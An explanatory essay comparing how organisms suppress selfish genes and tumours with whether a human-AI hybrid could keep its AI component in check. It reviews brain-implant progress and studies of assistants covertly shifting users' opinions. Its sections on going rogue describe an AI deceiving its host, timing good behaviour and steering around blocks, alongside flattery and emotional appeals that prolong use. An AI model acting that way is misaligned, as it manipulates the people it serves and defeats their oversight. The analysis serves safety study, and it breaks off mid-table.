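# Why a human-AI hybrid lacks the conditions that let organisms police rogue parts

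## How organisms suppress rogue parts, and the proposal to merge with AI

A human-AI hybrid is a human and an AI system coupled so closely, for instance through a brain implant, that they act as one agent. Nobody has built one, but some technologists, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman, promote merging as an answer to the danger that advanced AI will overtake people. On this view, an AI that has become part of us is no longer a rival.

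A comparison with organisms seems to favour merging with AI. An organism contains genes that can spread at its expense and cells that can turn into tumours, but it mostly keeps both in check. A human-AI hybrid might likewise keep its AI component in check. Whether it would depends on how organisms do this and whether a hybrid could do the same.

### Why an organism has internal conflict

Natural selection favours whatever gets more copies of itself into the next generation. Most genes can do this only by helping the organism that carries them to survive and breed. But some stretches of DNA can become common even when they harm their carriers, either by getting into more than their share of the offspring or by copying themselves into new places in the genome. The Swedish botanist Gunnar Östergren described this idea in 1945, when he wrote that certain surplus chromosomes in plants "need only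 be useful to themselves". *Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018) defines such an element as a genetic segment that enhances its own transmission at the expense of other genes in the genome, even if the organism gains nothing or is harmed. The word "selfish" describes this outcome and does not imply a motive.

An element can harm its carriers and still spread if it reaches enough of their offspring. Suppose that it is rare, so that each carrier has a single copy, and that an ordinary parent has two offspring. An ordinary gene reaches half of them, so each copy leaves one copy and the gene's frequency stays level. If the element instead reaches a fraction k of the offspring but reduces their number by a fraction s, each copy leaves 2k(1 − s) copies, and the element spreads whenever this is more than 1. For example, an element that reached 90 per cent of the offspring could reduce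 their number by 40 per cent and still grow by 8 per cent a generation.

Selfish genetic elements need sex and outbreeding to spread, according to a rule that Gregory Hurst and John Werren proposed in 2001 and Ågren and Clark report. Without sex, a harmful element stays with the descendants of its first carrier, and lineages free of it out-reproduce them. Mating with outsiders moves the element into new lineages every generation, so it can spread even though it harms its carriers.

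The best-studied genetic element that biases inheritance is Segregation Distorter, in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. It is an altered version of a gene called Ran-GAP that acts on a stretch of repeated DNA, Responder, which comes in sensitive and insensitive forms. When a male has the distorter on one chromosome and sensitive Responder DNA on the matching one, the sperm that receive the sensitive chromosome die, so more than half of the remaining sperm carry the distorter. A chromosome with both the distorter and sensitive Responder DNA would destroy the sperm that carried it, and geneticists do not find that combination. Ågren and Clark describe how populations can cycle as a result, with insensitive chromosomes spreading where the distorter is common and sensitive ones returning where it is not.

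Cells can do something similar within a single lifetime. The cells of an animal's body descend from one fertilised egg and start out nearly identical, but they mutate as they divide. Cancer arises when a mutant cell divides without restraint and leaves more descendants than its neighbours. A tumour's cells ordinarily die with the body they kill, but in the Tasmanian devil, an Australian marsupial, a facial cancer spreads from animal to animal like an infection. Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019), in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, a review of cooperation across biology, attribute its spread to the devils' low diversity in the genes that let an immune system recognise foreign tissue, which leaves many devils unable to reject the tumour. The cancer threatens the species, although the devils seem to be evolving resistance.

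Segregation Distorter and the devil's tumour are both rogue parts because each gains at the expense of the whole it belongs to. The term also covers a part that pursues its own goals at the whole's expense. An AI system might do this, though genes and tumours don't literally have goals.

### Policing, and how widespread it is

Policing is any mechanism by which other parts of a whole punish a rogue part, or prevent or cancel its gains. In animals it takes four main forms.

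- Gene silencing: small RNA molecules shut down transposable elements, which are stretches of DNA that move or copy themselves around the genome.
- Fair meiosis: the cell division that produces eggs and sperm gives each of a parent's two copies of a gene a 50 per cent chance of reaching any one offspring.
- Programmed cell death: a cell with damaged DNA, or one that has begun to multiply abnormally, destroys itself.
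- Immune killing: the immune system finds tumour cells and destroys them.

Silencing can arise quickly. American populations of fruit flies took less than 40 years to evolve a way to silence the P element, a transposable element that causes sterility and other defects in some crosses. A gene that cancels the effect of a selfish genetic element is called a suppressor. Cell death seems to matter most in organisms with many cells that could go wrong. Elephants have several copies of the tumour-suppressing gene TP53, while humans have one. Elephant cells self-destruct far more readily after DNA damage, and a smaller share of elephants die of cancer despite their size.

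Ågren and colleagues use the word "enforcement" for all this, and by their definition it covers any action that has evolved at least partly because it curbs selfishness among cooperating partners. They also give the definition a mathematical form. Take one member of an alliance with n partners. Let zᵢ stand for how selfishly partner i behaves, let βᵢ stand for how much that partner's behaviour affects the member, and let a stand for what the member invests in enforcement. The selfishness that the member experiences is then

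y(a) = β₁(a)z₁(a) + β₂(a)z₂(a) + … + βₙ(a)zₙ(a)

A trait is selfish if more of it raises its bearer's reproductive success and lowers that of others. An investment is enforcement if more of it lowers y. The formula allows two ways to do this. A member can reduce β for its selfish partners by interacting with them less, which includes killing them or keeping them out. The review calls this partner choice. A member can also reduce z by changing what its partners do, as when a genome silences a transposable element. The review calls this partner manipulation.

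Using this definition, Ågren and colleagues find enforcement at every level of life: in genomes, complex cells, multicellular bodies, animal societies and partnerships between species. Honeybee workers stop one another from reproducing. Fig trees abort fruits in which a wasp has laid eggs without pollinating the flowers, and wasps pollinate most in the fig species that do this most reliably. The bobtail squid, perhaps the most surprising case, takes in luminous bacteria from its surroundings and uses their light to hunt and hide. It has several ways of admitting the right species and harming bacteria that do not glow. These remove nearly all selfish behaviour, even though the squid is unrelated to the bacteria and does not inherit them from its parents.

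Much of the evidence comes from cases where enforcement is missing, because effective enforcement leaves little to observe. Biologists often discover a selfish element and its suppressor only when they cross two populations and the offspring inherit the element without its suppressor. The alpine plant *Arabis alpina* seems to have lost effective control of one class of transposable elements, and its genome now holds more DNA from such elements than some related species have in their entire genomes. Workers in some honeybee lineages lay eggs and evade policing by other workers, which can cause whole colonies to collapse.

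The review adds mathematical models of different kinds of alliance, from early replicating molecules to flowers and their pollinators. In all of them, selfish variants undermine cooperation when there is no enforcement, and enforcement evolves over a wide range of conditions, though less readily where it lowers the enforcer's own fitness. One result bears closely on merging. Replicating molecules that share a cell also share an interest in its survival. That interest is too weak to produce much cooperation directly, but it is strong enough to favour enforcement, which then makes cooperation possible.

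The phrase "every level" calls for some caution. Ågren and colleagues concede that their survey covers only cases where someone has looked for enforcement, which is partly why they turn to models. A survey of living alliances also leaves out those that broke up because nothing enforced the arrangement. The review is therefore good evidence that lasting alliances tend to have enforcement, but much weaker evidence that a new alliance will acquire it.

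Engelhardt and Taborsky (2020), in *Broad definitions of enforcement are unhelpful for understanding evolutionary mechanisms of cooperation*, agree that enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation. But they object to the review's use of the word, and they fault it for not separating manipulation that works by helping from manipulation that works by harming. A bean plant that sends more nutrients to the root nodules where bacteria supply it with nitrogen, and an ant that pins down a nestmate who challenges the breeding female, both count as enforcers under the review's definition. Ågren, Davies and Foster (2020), in *Reply to: Broad definitions of enforcement*, answered in the same issue: "We find no merit in these points." The exchange does not cast doubt on the mechanisms themselves. Still, a wider definition makes it easier to find examples of enforcement at every level, and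 the distinction between helping and harming would matter to an engineer, since rewarding an AI system for good conduct and disabling it for bad conduct are different designs.

The review's definition is also narrow in requiring that the action evolve. A safeguard that a company builds into a product does not evolve in the biological sense. The word "policing" has no such requirement, so a designed mechanism can count if it suppresses rogue parts.

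Some of the alliances in the review became new individuals, and the biologist David Queller distinguished two ways this can happen. In a fraternal transition, the partners are relatives, like the cells of a body, and one can give up its own reproduction because the others pass on the same genes. In an egalitarian transition, the partners are unrelated, as when a bacterium began living inside another cell and became the mitochondrion, and no partner gains by sacrificing itself for the other's genes. A merger between a human and an AI system would have to be egalitarian.

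### The proposal to merge

Altman, who heads OpenAI, makes the case for merging with AI in *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post. He argues that superhuman AI is going to happen unless humanity destroys itself first, and that "a merge is probably our best-case scenario". His reason is that two species will fight if both want to be dominant and only one can be. A merge would leave no second species, and Altman hopes for "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". The alternative he describes is that humans serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control) and fade into a side branch of evolution.

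Altman uses "merge" loosely. He writes that it might mean electrodes in the brain or just a very close friendship with a chatbot, and he thinks it has already begun, with phones that tell people what to do and social media feeds that determine how they feel. A hybrid in the sense used here would require a much tighter coupling. The essay also doesn't explain what would lead the members of the team to care about one another. Altman says people still have to work out what a successful merge looks like.

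He has returned to the theme since, with changes of tone. In a June 2025 post quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*, he wrote that "the merge happens slowly". According to The Nation (2026), he wrote on May 1, 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools "to augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. The magazine compared this with the 2017 essay, which it interpreted as saying that merging is our best chance of surviving superintelligence.

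Musk founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, in 2016. Vance reports in *The Merge*, a Life magazine cover story with the same title as Altman's essay, that Musk expects humans and machines to become one. Vance, who has followed Neuralink since 2018, describes "the Merge" as a Silicon Valley term for the moment when human and artificial intelligence fuse.

OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (January 15, 2026) announced a stake in Merge Labs, a start-up that Altman co-founded in a personal capacity. It gives the start-up's long-term mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". Merge Labs raised $252 million in its first funding round, which Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) connects with an expectation among investors that people will be willing, "and perhaps compelled",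 to augment their brains once AI is advanced enough. Because signals from the brain are limited and noisy, OpenAI expects the interface to rely on AI that can "interpret intent". In such a device, an AI system would stand between what the host (the human in the hybrid) means to do and what gets done.

### What brain implants can do in late 2026

The hardware is a long way from merging people with AI. Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026) reported in October that only about a hundred people worldwide had received an implanted brain-computer interface in clinical trials, counting the patients of Neuralink and of rivals such as Synchron, Paradromics and Precision Neuroscience. Merge Labs had not yet announced what applications it plans. Two of its co-founders, the researchers Sumner Norman and Tyson Aflalo, had earlier worked on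 reading the brain with ultrasound, which tracks blood flow as a proxy for neural activity.

On November 25, 2026, Neuralink reported having more than 30 participants and announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to begin a "pivotal" trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. The trial will enroll people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). The implant is still experimental, as Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026), and a successful trial would not automatically bring permission to sell it. Progress has been slower than Musk forecast. In July 2024 he spoke of a thousand patients by 2026, according to Clubic's *Elon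 Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*.

A surgical robot threads the implant's electrodes into the motor cortex, the brain region that directs movement, and software turns the activity there into commands for a computer. The implant has 1,024 electrodes, according to Ground News' *First UK User Describes Experience with Neuralink Brain Chip*, but in August 2024 Musk estimated that about 400 were giving signals in the second recipient. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* compared this with a failure rate of 80 to 85 per cent in the first recipient. Neuralink says that signals have improved since.

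Participants use the implant to move a cursor, play games, write code and draw. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which draws on the company's own publications, reports that some have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, and that one has fed himself with a robotic arm. It gives 8 to 10 bits per second as the average rate for an able-bodied person using a mouse. Neuralink now claims a record of 11.32 bits per second, according to an October Russian news item, *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* (2026). That would be enough to pick two or three letters a second if all letters were equally likely. These are the company's figures, from a small group of volunteers.

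Neuralink uses AI in two ways. The first is in the decoder. The company has trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of recordings from its participants, and it says that some of them now need only ten minutes a week to recalibrate the system, down from ten minutes a day. The second use is newer and closer to what advocates of merging have in mind. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reported in November that a man in Neuralink's speech trial could use his implant to give orders to Grok, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a computer. He is the only person to have tested this prototype, and Neuralink has published no detailed data on its speed, accuracy or reliability.

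Even in this case, the AI agent runs outside the skull, and the man uses it much as other people use theirs, with the implant in place of a keyboard. Signals also travel only from brain to machine. Neuralink has designed an implant that would send signals to the brain to give blind people sight, but no human has received it. A hybrid that acts as one agent is therefore still hypothetical, and any account of how it would behave is a projection.

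### The argument in premises

The case against relying on a merger starts from four conditions that hold inside organisms. The first is relatedness, which biologists write as r. It measures how much more likely than chance two parties are to share the same genes, from 0 (no more likely than chance) to 1 (clones). The second is shared reproductive fate, which means that parts can leave descendants only when the whole reproduces. The third is a long evolutionary history, and the fourth is a rough parity of power among the parts. An engineered substitute is a feature designed to do in a hybrid what one of these conditions does in an organism. The capability gap is how far the AI component exceeds its host in the abilities that matter for deceiving, resisting or replacing it.

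1. Organisms keep their rogue parts in check thanks to four conditions: relatedness, shared reproductive fate, long evolutionary time and a rough parity of power among the parts.
2. A human-AI hybrid lacks each of them. The AI component has no genes in common with its host, people can copy it whether or not the host has children, the partnership has no evolutionary history, and the AI may be far more capable than the human.
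3. No engineered substitute for the missing conditions suffices when the capability gap is large.
4. Therefore merging with an AI system far more capable than its host would not by itself keep that system in line.

In the first premise, "thanks to" has to mean that organisms need each of the four conditions to police their parts well. If they could do so without one of the conditions, its absence from a hybrid would prove little. The words "by itself" limit the conclusion. Someone who accepts it can still hold that a hybrid would be safe, provided that the AI was trustworthy before the merger or that something other than the merger restrains it.

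## What it would mean for the AI component to go rogue

A cancer cell is rogue and harms the body even though it has no goals. Most warnings about AI instead describe a system that pursues its own goal and may deceive people to achieve it. An AI component could go rogue in either way, and the four conditions do not apply equally to both.

In the transmission sense, an AI component goes rogue when one version has a feature that harms the host and also leads people to copy that version, keep it or use it more. A version that people use more because it helps them is not rogue. The system doesn't need goals for this to happen. Suppose one version of an assistant leaves its host uneasy whenever the host switches it off. If hosts leave it on for that reason, and the maker builds its next version from whichever one people used most, the feature spreads despite the harm. Whether this counts as reproduction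 in Darwin's sense is a separate question.

In the goal sense, an AI component goes rogue when it pursues ends that its host does not share, at the host's expense. Here, a system "pursues" an end if it tends to bring that end about and tends to find another route when one is blocked. It need not be conscious or feel any desire.

A companion app could spread by prolonging conversations without having any goals. A system with goals could work against its host for years but exist in only one copy and leave no successor. Spreading and pursuing goals can also occur together, since a system with goals can often achieve more of them by staying in use.

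### Which condition bears on which sense

Relatedness matters to the transmission sense of going rogue because it gives body cells a common stake in which genes get passed on. It has little to do with agreement about goals, since even identical twins can want incompatible things. An AI component that shares no genes with its host might still share the host's goals, just as two strangers can want the same thing.

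Shared reproductive fate also mainly affects how features spread. If a version of the AI could spread only when its hosts did well, a feature that harmed them would limit its own spread. Shared fate would influence a system with goals only indirectly, because the effect depends on whether those goals require the system to keep running. If they don't, shared fate would give the system no reason to spare the host.

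Over evolutionary time, genomes could evolve suppressors against elements that were already spreading. This slow process offers less protection against a system that pursues goals, because such a system could change its tactics in an afternoon.

Power matters in both senses of going rogue, because the other parts cannot police a rogue part unless they can detect it and cancel its gains. It matters more in the goal sense, because a system that plans could choose when to deceive its host and when to behave well. A tumour has no such foresight and escapes the immune system through mutation and selection.

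Three of the four conditions are mainly about the spread of copies, while the usual fear about AI is about its goals. This limits what the comparison with organisms can show. Because the AI component is not related to its host, common descent will not give it the host's interests, but this does not mean that its interests will conflict with the host's. Determining whether they will requires looking at AI systems themselves.

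### A decoder that translates neural signals

The simplest candidate for an AI component is a decoder for people who have lost the ability to speak. In one common design, software estimates which speech sounds a person is attempting, and a language model then chooses the words that best fit those sounds. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a survey of the field, lists a system from 2021 with a vocabulary of 50 words and one from 2023 with 125,000, which got 23.8 per cent of words wrong. More recently, one person used a decoder at home for over 3,800 hours, including idle time, and produced 1.96 million words at 56 words a minute. When this person copied set sentences, 99.2 per cent of the words were correct. Conversation has no set sentences to compare with, so accuracy was rated instead, and 92 per cent of ratings were "at least mostly correct", counting sentences that the user had corrected.

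This decoder can err in a consistent direction, but it would be odd to say it has goals of its own. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Neurons to Conversation*, a review from the company Tether Evo, that decoding words or meanings rather than sounds or movements may let the language model's predictions dominate the neural evidence. A host who attempts an unusual sentence might then get a more ordinary one.

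The transmission sense fits a little better. If clinics chose decoders by how fluent the output sounded, they would keep the version that guessed most smoothly, even where it guessed wrong. For now, the host checks the decoder by reading its text and correcting it. That check may weaken with use because, as Khajehnejad and colleagues stress, users also adapt their neural activity to the decoder. After a year of mutual adjustment, it could be hard to say what the host would have produced without the decoder.

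### A copilot that completes the movement

An AI copilot infers what the user wants and helps to carry it out. Johannes Lee and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested one in a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in September 2025. According to *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (UCLA Samueli School of Engineering, 2025), the four participants wore caps that recorded the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Three had no motor impairment and one was paralysed from the waist down. A neural network extracted features from the recordings, and a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking something from noisy measurements, used them to estimate the intended movement. A second AI system watched through a camera, inferred the goal and guided a cursor or robotic arm towards it.

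In one task, participants moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for at least half a second. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review, reports that unimpaired participants hit targets at 2.1 times their usual rate with the copilot, and the paralysed participant at 3.9 times his. In the other task, they used a robotic arm to move four blocks to designated positions. The paralysed participant could not do this without the copilot, but with it he succeeded 93 per cent of the time and took about six and a half minutes.

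In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer at Miguel Hernández University of Elche who did not take part in the work, called it a preliminary proof of concept. He pointed out that it involved one patient and no control group, and that the tasks did not simulate daily life. He also thought the AI reduced the user's mental effort "without taking control away from the user".

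The experiment could hardly have shown otherwise, because the researchers chose the targets, so the participant and the copilot had the same goal from the start. At home, a man might reach for a glass and change his mind halfway. A copilot that finished the movement would have got his goal wrong, but it would not yet be pursuing a goal of its own. If an insurer instead paid for a version that completed reaches for water and stalled on reaches for wine, the copilot would serve a goal that the man did not share, and he might blame the failures on a poor signal.

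A copilot could go rogue in the transmission sense if its maker chose between versions by test score. Keeping whichever version finished tasks fastest would favour versions that committed early to a guess and were slow to give way when the user changed their mind. In Lee's tasks, the copilot could be both fast and obedient because nobody changed their mind.

### Assistants that shift what people say and believe

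Experiments with writing and speech assistants provide the best evidence that an AI system can steer its users in directions they did not choose. None of the experiments involves an implant, but an AI component that suggested words or arguments to its host would perform the same function as these assistants.

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment in which most of the 616 participants talked aloud about feminism with OpenAI's GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes. The researchers told the model to maintain that feminism had gone too far or not far enough, or gave it no position. A control group recorded their own views without talking to an AI. Although the researchers never told the model to persuade anyone, opinions moved towards whichever position it was assigned, and they moved further when that position was pro-feminist. Opinions also moved in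 the pro-feminist direction when the model had no assigned position. The experiment covers only one topic and one model, which is now old, but it suggests that leaving an assistant without instructions does not make it neutral.

Assistants also alter people's text. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. Models from all five families they tested pushed posts in particular directions, for example towards gun control and against atheism. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that models changed the meaning of essays even when asked only to correct the grammar. The models' revisions shifted the essays in a common direction, whereas people revising the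 same essays made smaller and more varied changes. In a separate experiment with people, extensive use of a model led to nearly 70 per cent more essays that stayed neutral on the assigned question.

A small push on each post can add up. Tsirtsis and colleagues model a network in which everyone's posts pass through the same AI system. Let λ be the weight that each person gives to their original opinion, and let 1 − m be the strength with which the AI pulls posts towards its own neutral point. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is balanced across the network, the final shift in average opinion is the AI's one-off bias multiplied by

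(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

With λ at 0.3 and m at 0.9, the multiplier is about 1.9. In simulations on real social networks, the shift reached 8.9 times the one-off bias. These results come from a model of opinion, but they suggest why a bias too slight for any one host to notice could still matter if many hosts shared the same AI component.

People may not notice when an AI tool shifts their views. Mor Naaman of Cornell University and his team had participants write short essays on issues such as the death penalty, some with an autocomplete tool that the researchers had biased. The preprint, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, describes two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, which covered the published version in March 2026, reports that people who saw the biased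 suggestions ended almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale, even if they accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of those with AI help called it "reasonable and balanced". The work extends *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), in which 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, and an opinionated assistant changed both their posts and their views.

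The researchers in these autocomplete studies acted as the maker by giving the assistant a position that its users had not asked for. The results are good evidence that someone else's goal can influence a user through an assistant without the user noticing, but they don't establish how often commercial assistants serve such goals.

The evidence is thinner for the transmission sense. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) cites research in which AI companions kept users talking longer by making emotional appeals as the users said goodbye. Such a feature increases use whether or not it benefits the user. Sycophancy, which means flattering users and avoiding disagreement, could work the same way. Frantzi and colleagues found it in nearly every conversation, and it was linked to how people experienced the exchange but not to whether they changed their minds. Neither finding shows that versions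 with these features displace versions without them. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too sycophantic, so a maker can act against such a feature when it becomes obvious.

### If the AI is part of the host's mind

A defender of merging can object that all this assumes two parties, whereas a real merger would leave only one. In their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a mind can include things outside the skull. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there, much as other people recall it. Clark and Chalmers conclude that the notebook is part of Otto's mind, because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what it contains.

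By that standard, an implanted AI system that a host used all day and never doubted would be part of the host's mind too. If it also had no goals of its own, it could break down but could hardly betray anyone. The host would need maintenance rather than policing, just as someone with a failing memory needs treatment. Anyone who defines a hybrid as one agent seems to concede that its AI component could hardly go rogue.

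The objection is convincing for the decoder and fairly convincing for the copilot in Lee's experiment. But part of a whole can still go rogue. A tumour cell is part of the body and has no goals, yet the body still benefits when the immune system kills it. So even if Clark and Chalmers are right about minds, an AI component could go rogue in the transmission sense.

In the goal sense, whether the AI component can go rogue depends on whether it has ends separate from its host's. Otto wrote his own notebook. Clark and Chalmers considered also requiring that he had consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, though they were unsure that this was necessary. An AI component would often fail that requirement, because it produces content that its host has never considered. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people who write with AI shift from drawing ideas out of memory to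 evaluating and elaborating on what the AI presents. A company trained the system that produces this content, can update it and may want to profit from it, and any of these could introduce an end that the host does not share. The more automatically a host accepts what the AI supplies, the better the AI qualifies as part of the host's mind, and the less likely the host is to notice when it serves someone else's ends.

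### What would show that it has separate ends

A consistent lean is not enough to show that the AI component has gone rogue. Mistakes about what people mean should go in different directions, so a push in the same direction across users with different views needs another explanation, but that may be only a habit picked up in training. Tsirtsis and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (r = 0.41) between the opinions that models expressed when asked and the direction in which they pushed other people's posts. For example, the models spoke favourably of atheism but edited posts against it. They therefore do not seem to have been pursuing a settled view.

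It would be more telling if the lean changed when the maker changed something and users' requests stayed the same. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested this on a feature of the social network X that uses the AI model Grok to explain posts. They gave Grok X's published instructions, along with 39 posts in favour of abortion rights and 39 against, and collected 1,170 claims from it. Grok's claims supported the post's stance more often for anti-abortion posts than for pro-choice posts, by an estimated 24 percentage points. The researchers then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. One guideline was to "provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". Including it raised the gap by about 20 points, and the gap that remained without it was not statistically significant.

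This traces the lean to a choice by the company rather than to anything the user asked for. It does not show that X wanted Grok to favour one side on abortion, which the guideline never mentions, or that Grok had a goal in the full sense. Most of the lean disappeared along with the instruction, whereas a system pursuing an outcome would have tended to reach it by another route. The most worrying evidence would be an AI component that kept steering its host towards the same result after the host or an auditor had blocked the usual way of getting there.

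The host's reaction is also evidence of whether the AI has gone rogue. If people accept a change in their views after learning how it came about, it is harder to say that the AI worked against them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that pointed out an AI agent's manipulative tactics during the conversation. Across eight topics, participants moved an average of 15.3 points towards the agent's objective on a 100-point scale without the interface, and 3.3 points with it. Most of the shift therefore depended on people not recognising the tactics.

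General warnings have a mixed record. Naaman told Scientific American that his team had warned people before and after the writing task that the AI was biased, and "nothing helped". *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a better outcome for a warning given before a conversation with a persuasive AI, though in one of its studies, some participants were also told about that AI's specific motives. The tasks differ too much to say which kind of warning works best. For a host, though, a label on the particular sentence that is steering them is more useful than a reminder that the assistant may be biased. Producing that label requires something outside the AI component that can recognise what the component is doing.

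## Genetic relatedness, and copying the host's goals in its place

Most cells in a healthy body cooperate, and the usual explanation is that they are close relatives. The theory comes from the British biologist William Hamilton, who worked out in 1964 when natural selection can favour an act that reduces the actor's own reproduction and increases someone else's. Such an act can spread when

rb > c

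Here c is the number of offspring the actor gives up, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is the relatedness between them. r discounts the benefit by how likely the recipient is to carry the same gene for helping. If the actor gives up one offspring, a relative with r = 0.25 must gain more than four. Low relatedness makes the reproductive interests of a group's members diverge, which promotes selfish behaviour, according to *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies*.

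A human body grows from one fertilised egg, so r between its cells starts close to 1 and the rule reduces to b > c. Most cells therefore gain nothing by defecting. A liver cell, for example, leaves no descendants in the next generation, but the body's eggs or sperm come from cells with the same genes. If the liver cell stopped working and multiplied, it would only make more copies of genes the body was already passing on, and lower the body's chance of doing so.

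Starting each generation from a single cell also keeps r high. Mutations accumulate as a body's cells divide, so if animals reproduced by shedding a lump of cells, the offspring would inherit a mixture of lineages, including any selfish ones. An offspring that starts from one cell inherits one genome. If that genome contains a selfish mutation, all the offspring's cells have it, so there are no unmutated neighbours to exploit and the whole body does badly.

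Mutation creates exceptions within an organism's lifetime. *Does High Relatedness Promote Cheater‐Free Multicellularity in Synthetic Lifecycles?*, by Inglis, Ryu and colleagues, notes that cheating mutants can arise even among genetically identical cells and break down cooperation. A cell with a new cancer-starting mutation still shares almost all of its genome with its neighbours, but none of them has the mutation, so relatedness for that mutation is effectively 0. Such a mutation is likely to arise somewhere in a large body. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank, interviewed in Reflections on Papers Past's *Revisiting Frank 1995* (2019), recalls that this was one reason theorists in the 1980s doubted that relatedness alone could keep a body's cells cooperating.

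### Groups that grow from one cell and groups that assemble

Some organisms instead form groups when separate cells come together, which lets researchers test how much relatedness matters. *Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity* (Fisher, Cornwallis and West, 2013) compared 168 species. In 149 of them, cells stay with their parent cell after division, so the group is a clone. In the other 19, cells aggregate and may be unrelated.

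Nine of the 12 lineages with clonal groups had become obligately multicellular, meaning that they can complete their life cycle only as a multicellular organism. None of the five lineages with aggregating groups had. Species with clonal groups also had about six times as many types of cell and were about twice as likely to have sterile cells, which do not reproduce. Clonal groups were about a hundred times larger on average, but this difference was not statistically significant.

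Five lineages is a small number, and starting from a single cell not only raises relatedness but also gives the cells a common developmental history, which could make it easier for them to specialise. Fisher and colleagues accept that this history affects which arrangements are possible, but they argue that it does not explain why selection favours a cell that gives up its own reproduction. Their results also held when they repeated the analysis without assuming that relatedness was the cause. The comparison is good evidence that relatedness helps cells of one species to become a single organism, but it does not cover partnerships between unrelated species. Relatedness was also not sufficient, because three of the 12 clonal lineages never became obligately multicellular.

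Slime moulds show what can happen when relatedness falls. *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives as single cells in soil until food runs out. The cells then gather into a fruiting body, in which some die to form a stalk and the rest become spores at the top. When strains mix, a strain that contributes less to the stalk forms more of the spores. Fisher and colleagues cite an experiment in which *Dictyostelium* kept at low relatedness lost the ability to form fruiting bodies.

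*Botryllus schlosseri* is a sea squirt that lives in colonies. Each colony consists of many small animals that share blood vessels and replace themselves with new buds every week. Two neighbouring colonies can fuse their vessels if they share a version of a recognition gene, which mostly restricts fusion to relatives. After fusion, the stem cells that make eggs and sperm travel through the shared blood into the new buds of both colonies. According to *Increased collective migration correlates with germline stem cell competition*, one genotype then outcompetes the other and becomes the only source of eggs and sperm for later generations, even if the connection between the colonies is cut.

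Researchers have traced such takeovers by colour. *Stem Cells and Innate Immunity in Aquatic Invertebrates* describes an experiment in which colonies with different pigment genes fused for a few days, were separated, and then bred with a third type. Some of their offspring had the former partner's colours, and this continued through 15 generations of budding. In a few cases, all the offspring came from the former partner's cells. *Invertebrate Immunity, Natural Transplantation Immunity, Somatic and Germ Cell Parasitism* reports that one partner often absorbs the other's tissue completely, yet the absorbed partner's reproductive cells survive and take over some or all of the surviving partner's gonads.

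The sea squirt's recognition gene lets a colony fuse with partners that are related but not identical, and this degree of relatedness is too low to prevent one colony from taking over the other. The victim keeps feeding and budding as before, so its appearance doesn't reveal that it is raising another colony's offspring.

### Whether policing needs relatedness

These cases show that relatedness promotes cooperation. The argument about hybrids depends on a stronger claim, that organisms could not police their rogue parts well without relatedness. The bobtail squid is evidence against this claim, because it polices bacteria unrelated to it. The theory of policing also counts against the claim.

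The standard model is in Frank (1995), *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, and he explains it more fully in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary* (1996). Members of a group compete for a common resource. Let z be how hard one member competes and Z the group's average. The member gets a share z/Z of what the group produces, but competition reduces that output to 1 − Z. The member's reproductive success is therefore

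w = (z/Z)(1 − Z)

A member that competes slightly harder gets a larger share of a smaller total. The gain is proportional to (1 − r)/z and the loss to r/(1 − z), because r measures how far the rest of the group's behaviour moves with the member's own. Selection stops pushing when the two are equal, which happens at

z* = 1 − r

At that point the group produces r, as a fraction of what it would produce without any competition.

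Frank's r differs from ordinary relatedness because it counts the member itself as part of the group. In a group of N unrelated members, each makes up 1/N of the group average, so r is 1/N. An unrelated pair therefore has r = 0.5, although the two partners' relatedness to each other is 0. The last column of the table gives Frank's condition for policing to spread, which is derived below.

| Group | Frank's r | Competition without policing, z* | Group output | Policing can spread if its cost c is |
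|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | 1 | 0 | 1 | never |
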